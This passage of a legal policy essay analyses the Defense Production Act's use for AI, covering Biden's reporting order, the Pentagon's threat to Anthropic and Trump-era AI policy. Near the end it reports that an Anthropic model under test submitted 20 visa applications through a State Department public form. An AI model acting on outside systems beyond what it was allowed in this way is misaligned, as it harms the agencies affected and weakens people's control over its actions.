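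After Trump had revoked Biden's order, the Supreme Court again considered the president's economic powers. On 20 February 2026, it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize peacetime tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Trump had based the tariffs on that statute's power to "regulate" imports.

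Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, overstated the role of the major questions doctrine in writing that the Court had used it to strike down the tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, including Chief Justice John Roberts, SCOTUSblog reported. The other three reached the same result without it, so the ruling rests on the reading of the statute that all six shared.

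The decision does weaken one of Mehra's assumptions. She expected the doctrine to be less of an obstacle to an AI order aimed at foreign threats, because presidents have independent powers over foreign affairs. Trump lost even though he had justified his tariffs as a response to drug trafficking and trade deficits.

A reporting duty is also easier to defend in court than a tariff or a ban because Congress, in section 705, expressly authorized the president to "require such reports". A challenger could dispute only the purpose and extent of Biden's demands. The tariff case depended on whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them, and Roberts stressed that tariffs belong to the taxing power, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A ban on training large models would have been much harder to defend, because nothing in section 705 lets the president stop a company from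 doing anything. Rozenshtein writes that Congress clearly meant the Act as a whole to give presidents some control over industry, but that the government's position weakens as its demands move further from established uses.

### The lawsuit that never came

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 4.2 was lawful. Neither NetChoice nor anyone else seems to have brought the lawsuit that Carl Szabo predicted. Bullock and colleagues had found no such lawsuit by July 2024, and in October Bullock thought one was unlikely. Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced a lawsuit seeking records, but it did not challenge the order itself.

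The leading developers were best placed to sue, but they had asked BIS only to change details of the proposed rule. Other business groups also sought changes to its terms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), for example, asked BIS to require reports once a year instead of every quarter. Trump then revoked the order before BIS could finish the rule, which left no continuing duty to challenge.

Without a ruling, the best guides are the text of section 705 and lawyers' opinions of it. Bullock and colleagues called the critics' public arguments "legally dubious", but said it was difficult to judge how Section 4.2 would fare in court before anyone had sued. Three months later, Bullock wrote more firmly that the criticisms "were not legally sound". He is probably right about the clusters and most of the safety reports. He is less convincing on the BIS rule's open-ended questions, because the agency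 could have used them to ask about matters with no connection to national defense.

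## Whether the Act needs an emergency, and how it has been used before and since

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the provision behind the AI reports, does not require a national emergency. The president can use it whenever he needs information to administer the Act. Mike Rounds correctly told Politico in January 2024 that there was no national emergency on AI, since Biden had not declared one, but this does not matter legally under section 705. President George H.W. Bush complained in 1992 that section 705 would intrude on businesses in peacetime, which makes sense only if the power applies in peacetime.

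### Where emergencies appear in the Act

Under present law, the president may use Title I, the most coercive part of the Act, without an emergency. He may use it whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under one section of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4517, he must secure supplies of essential materials and technology for defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The Defense Department places 300,000 priority orders a year, too many for each to depend on an emergency.

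Under Title III, an emergency is a reason to relax the rules. Before the government buys or subsidizes new capacity under section 303, the president must formally determine that the help is needed, and Congress must pass a law if the spending to fix a shortfall exceeds $50 million. The president can waive both requirements during a national emergency. He can also waive them without one if he determines that the country must avert a shortage that would severely impair its defense. Biden used the waiver in February 2023 and Trump used it in April 2026.

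A bill now before Congress would bring Title I closer to the law the critics described. Under the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), the president could use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This implies that he doesn't need any of these today. The bill alone is weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes amend a law to spell out what they think it already means. But the Congressional Research Service describes these as additional conditions, which could replace a choice now left to the president's discretion.

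The bill helps the critics even less on section 705, because it would add no emergency condition for demands for information. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to answer and for officials who break the confidentiality rule. It would also stop the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense.

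The Republican-led House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none on 15 April 2026. After two years of complaints about Biden's order, its members voted to stiffen the penalties in section 705 rather than confine the section to emergencies. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

### Earlier uses of the Act

Americans for Prosperity called Biden's use of the Act "unprecedented". Whether it was depends on the earlier uses one compares it with, and most of the famous ones involved Title I.

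During the Korean War, the government used Title I to ration aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production, as Rozenshtein recounts. In the 1970s, officials used it to get materials to the builders of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline ahead of other customers. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to direct medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to where they were needed. In April 2020, Trump gave his agriculture secretary Title I powers over meat and poultry to keep processing plants open. Two years later, Biden used Title I to give infant formula makers priority for ingredients.

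Infant formula is further from the ordinary meaning of "national defense" than a model that might help someone build a weapon. Biden also interfered more directly with business in the formula case, because suppliers had to put some customers ahead of others. Still, these examples don't fully answer the critics, because in each case the government was trying to get a scarce product to the people who needed it. Biden was not trying to do that with AI.

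The industry surveys that Commerce conducts under section 705 are a better comparison. In 2011, as Bloomberg reported at the time, the department sent telecommunications companies a mandatory survey asking about foreign-made equipment in their networks and any unauthorized hardware they had found. Officials were worried about Chinese spying. Like the AI reports, the survey covered commercial companies and mostly civilian technology, and the government wanted to learn about a security danger more than a shortage.

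Unlike that survey, Biden's order asked for reports "on an ongoing basis". This had a partial precedent, since Commerce already required American arms exporters to report each year on "offsets", side deals in which a foreign buyer demands something extra, such as local factory work. But those companies sold weapons, and Congress had specifically ordered the collection of that information, which it had not done for regular reports from AI developers.

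An ordinary survey measures what an industry makes and whether it can make more, but Biden also asked companies about models they had only planned, and about what a terrorist or a hacker could do with their models. So "unprecedented" fairly describes a continuing duty to report on the dangers of a commercial product, but not the underlying power. The survey BIS sent out in January 2024 was closer to its usual work than the quarterly reports it later proposed.

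### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and threatened to use the Act against the company. Anthropic sold its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth had ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Amodei until 27 February to accept that term.

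Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. Under Biden's order, Anthropic had to describe its models to the government but could still choose its customers and terms. Title I might have required it to supply a service it had refused to sell.

The mildest power in Title I, putting the Pentagon's orders first, was not in dispute. It would have given the Pentagon faster access to the same Claude that other customers use. The powers to compel a contract and to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary are much less tested. Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

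The strength of the Pentagon's case depended on what it wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power somewhat helped the government's side of this argument.

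The Pentagon's case was weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compared such a demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies. If a company's choices in training a model count as editorial judgments, forced retraining would also have raised an unsettled free speech question.

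Rozenshtein argued that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, but didn't make every demand on an AI company lawful. The order may be an even weaker precedent for the Pentagon than that, because it relied on Section 705, which applies to "any person". Biden therefore never had to show that an AI model was a material or service that the government could allocate.

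Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and Hegseth let the deadline pass without using the Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts military contractors' dealings with a supplier. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Act, since the threat implied that Claude was essential to the military.

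### Which critics were consistent

Rozenshtein noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach" before a Republican administration threatened something far more coercive. This is a fair criticism of the party, but it applies less to Hegseth, who had not been a prominent critic of Biden's order, and to Trump, who had never committed himself to a narrow reading of the Act, even when he revoked the order.

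Rounds and Nancy Mace had the clearest reason to object to Hegseth's threat. Both had argued in 2024 that the Act was for emergencies, and Trump had not declared one over AI. By their reasoning, Hegseth needed an emergency to take a company's product on his own terms, just as Biden had needed one to ask a company questions. Kimbrell and Czerniawski had at least as much reason to object, since they had opposed a "very coercive provision" and regulation without Congress.

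Adam Thierer, by contrast, had said that the Act was about production and not restriction, and Hegseth was asking for a product. The twenty Republican attorneys general had likewise described the Act as a way for the president to order production for military defense, which is close to what the Pentagon threatened to do. Someone who accepted either argument could consistently condemn Biden's survey and tolerate Hegseth's threat. That is an odd result for people worried about government power, because the survey interfered with companies much less than Hegseth's demand would.

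Ted Cruz had left the Act out of his main statements on Biden's order, so he had no public legal position to contradict. In his 2026 Cato piece, Grabow criticizes administrations of both parties, which makes him one of the more consistent free-market critics. Democrats who had defended Biden's order could oppose the threat to Anthropic without changing their view of the law, since a power to ask questions does not imply a power to compel sales.

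The administration's energy spending is a further test for critics who said that Biden had stretched the Act beyond defense. Republicans in Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act in July 2025, with fossil fuel projects in mind, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The administration has since committed:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants;
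- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California;
- up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia;
- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical to American defense operations, but officials also promoted the projects as a way to lower household bills. Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, so this spending might satisfy Mace's test. The spending is harder to defend for anyone who thinks the Act should stay close to military production. Some members of Congress had opposed Biden's use of the same title to expand clean energy production, and they would have to explain why coal plants are different.

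### The Act's renewal

Most of the Act expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Kimbrell had suggested that Congress let the Act lapse if it would not reform it, but Congress revived it that November without major changes. In December, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 through the annual defense policy law, the Congressional Research Service reported.

Congress next extended the Act for an even shorter period, from 30 September to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). These votes are poor evidence of what members think of the Act, because the extension was one sentence in a bill to keep the whole government running.

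Lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). They could use it to extend the Act again, or they could pass H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until September 2031. If they do neither, most of the Act will lapse after 11 December, though the power to demand information will last two years longer.

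Mace complained that Biden's AI powers had "no logical sunset". The Act does have an expiry date, but Congress has usually extended it.

### Requests for information since the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order and for more than a year put no general reporting duty in its place. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their advanced models for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order "doesn't compel AI companies to share information about their latest models", Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

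Trump probably was not relying on the Defense Production Act in his order, because he didn't need it. A president can ask a company for information without any statute, as long as the company is free to refuse. The order's opening clause refers only to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), but this is weaker evidence, since Biden's opening clause was just as general and he cited the Act further down, in Section 4.2.

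The voluntary program could still gather much of the information that Biden's order required companies to report. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also warns that collecting sensitive details in federal systems could attract hackers, which was John Villasenor's objection to the mandatory reports. Voluntary reporting avoids the legal dispute, but the government may learn nothing about a developer that declines to join.

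The administration has sometimes gone beyond asking. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but doesn't give a legal basis for the requirement. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* that officials had still not published their framework for reviewing models. If Conner is right to call the framework a de facto licensing system, it is closer than Section 4.2 was to the permission system that Cathy McMorris Rodgers feared in 2023.

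That same month, officials abandoned the voluntary approach for information about AI incidents. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The model had not broken into the department's systems, and the department had processed none of the applications. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, calling this a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

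The task force announced no penalties, and Aydogan's account of its statement mentions neither the Defense Production Act nor any other statute. A week later its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, still had to build the system through which companies would report.

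A warning from the White House does not create a legal duty by itself. A company that ignored this one might lose government business or goodwill, but it is unclear what law it would have broken. Biden's demand had a firmer legal basis because section 705 has its own penalties and confidentiality rules. The Trump administration could use the same section to make incident reports mandatory. It would have a good case, since a model's unauthorized use of government systems is easy to connect to homeland security. Trump would then be using the Act much as Biden did, to require AI developers to tell the government about the dangers of their models.
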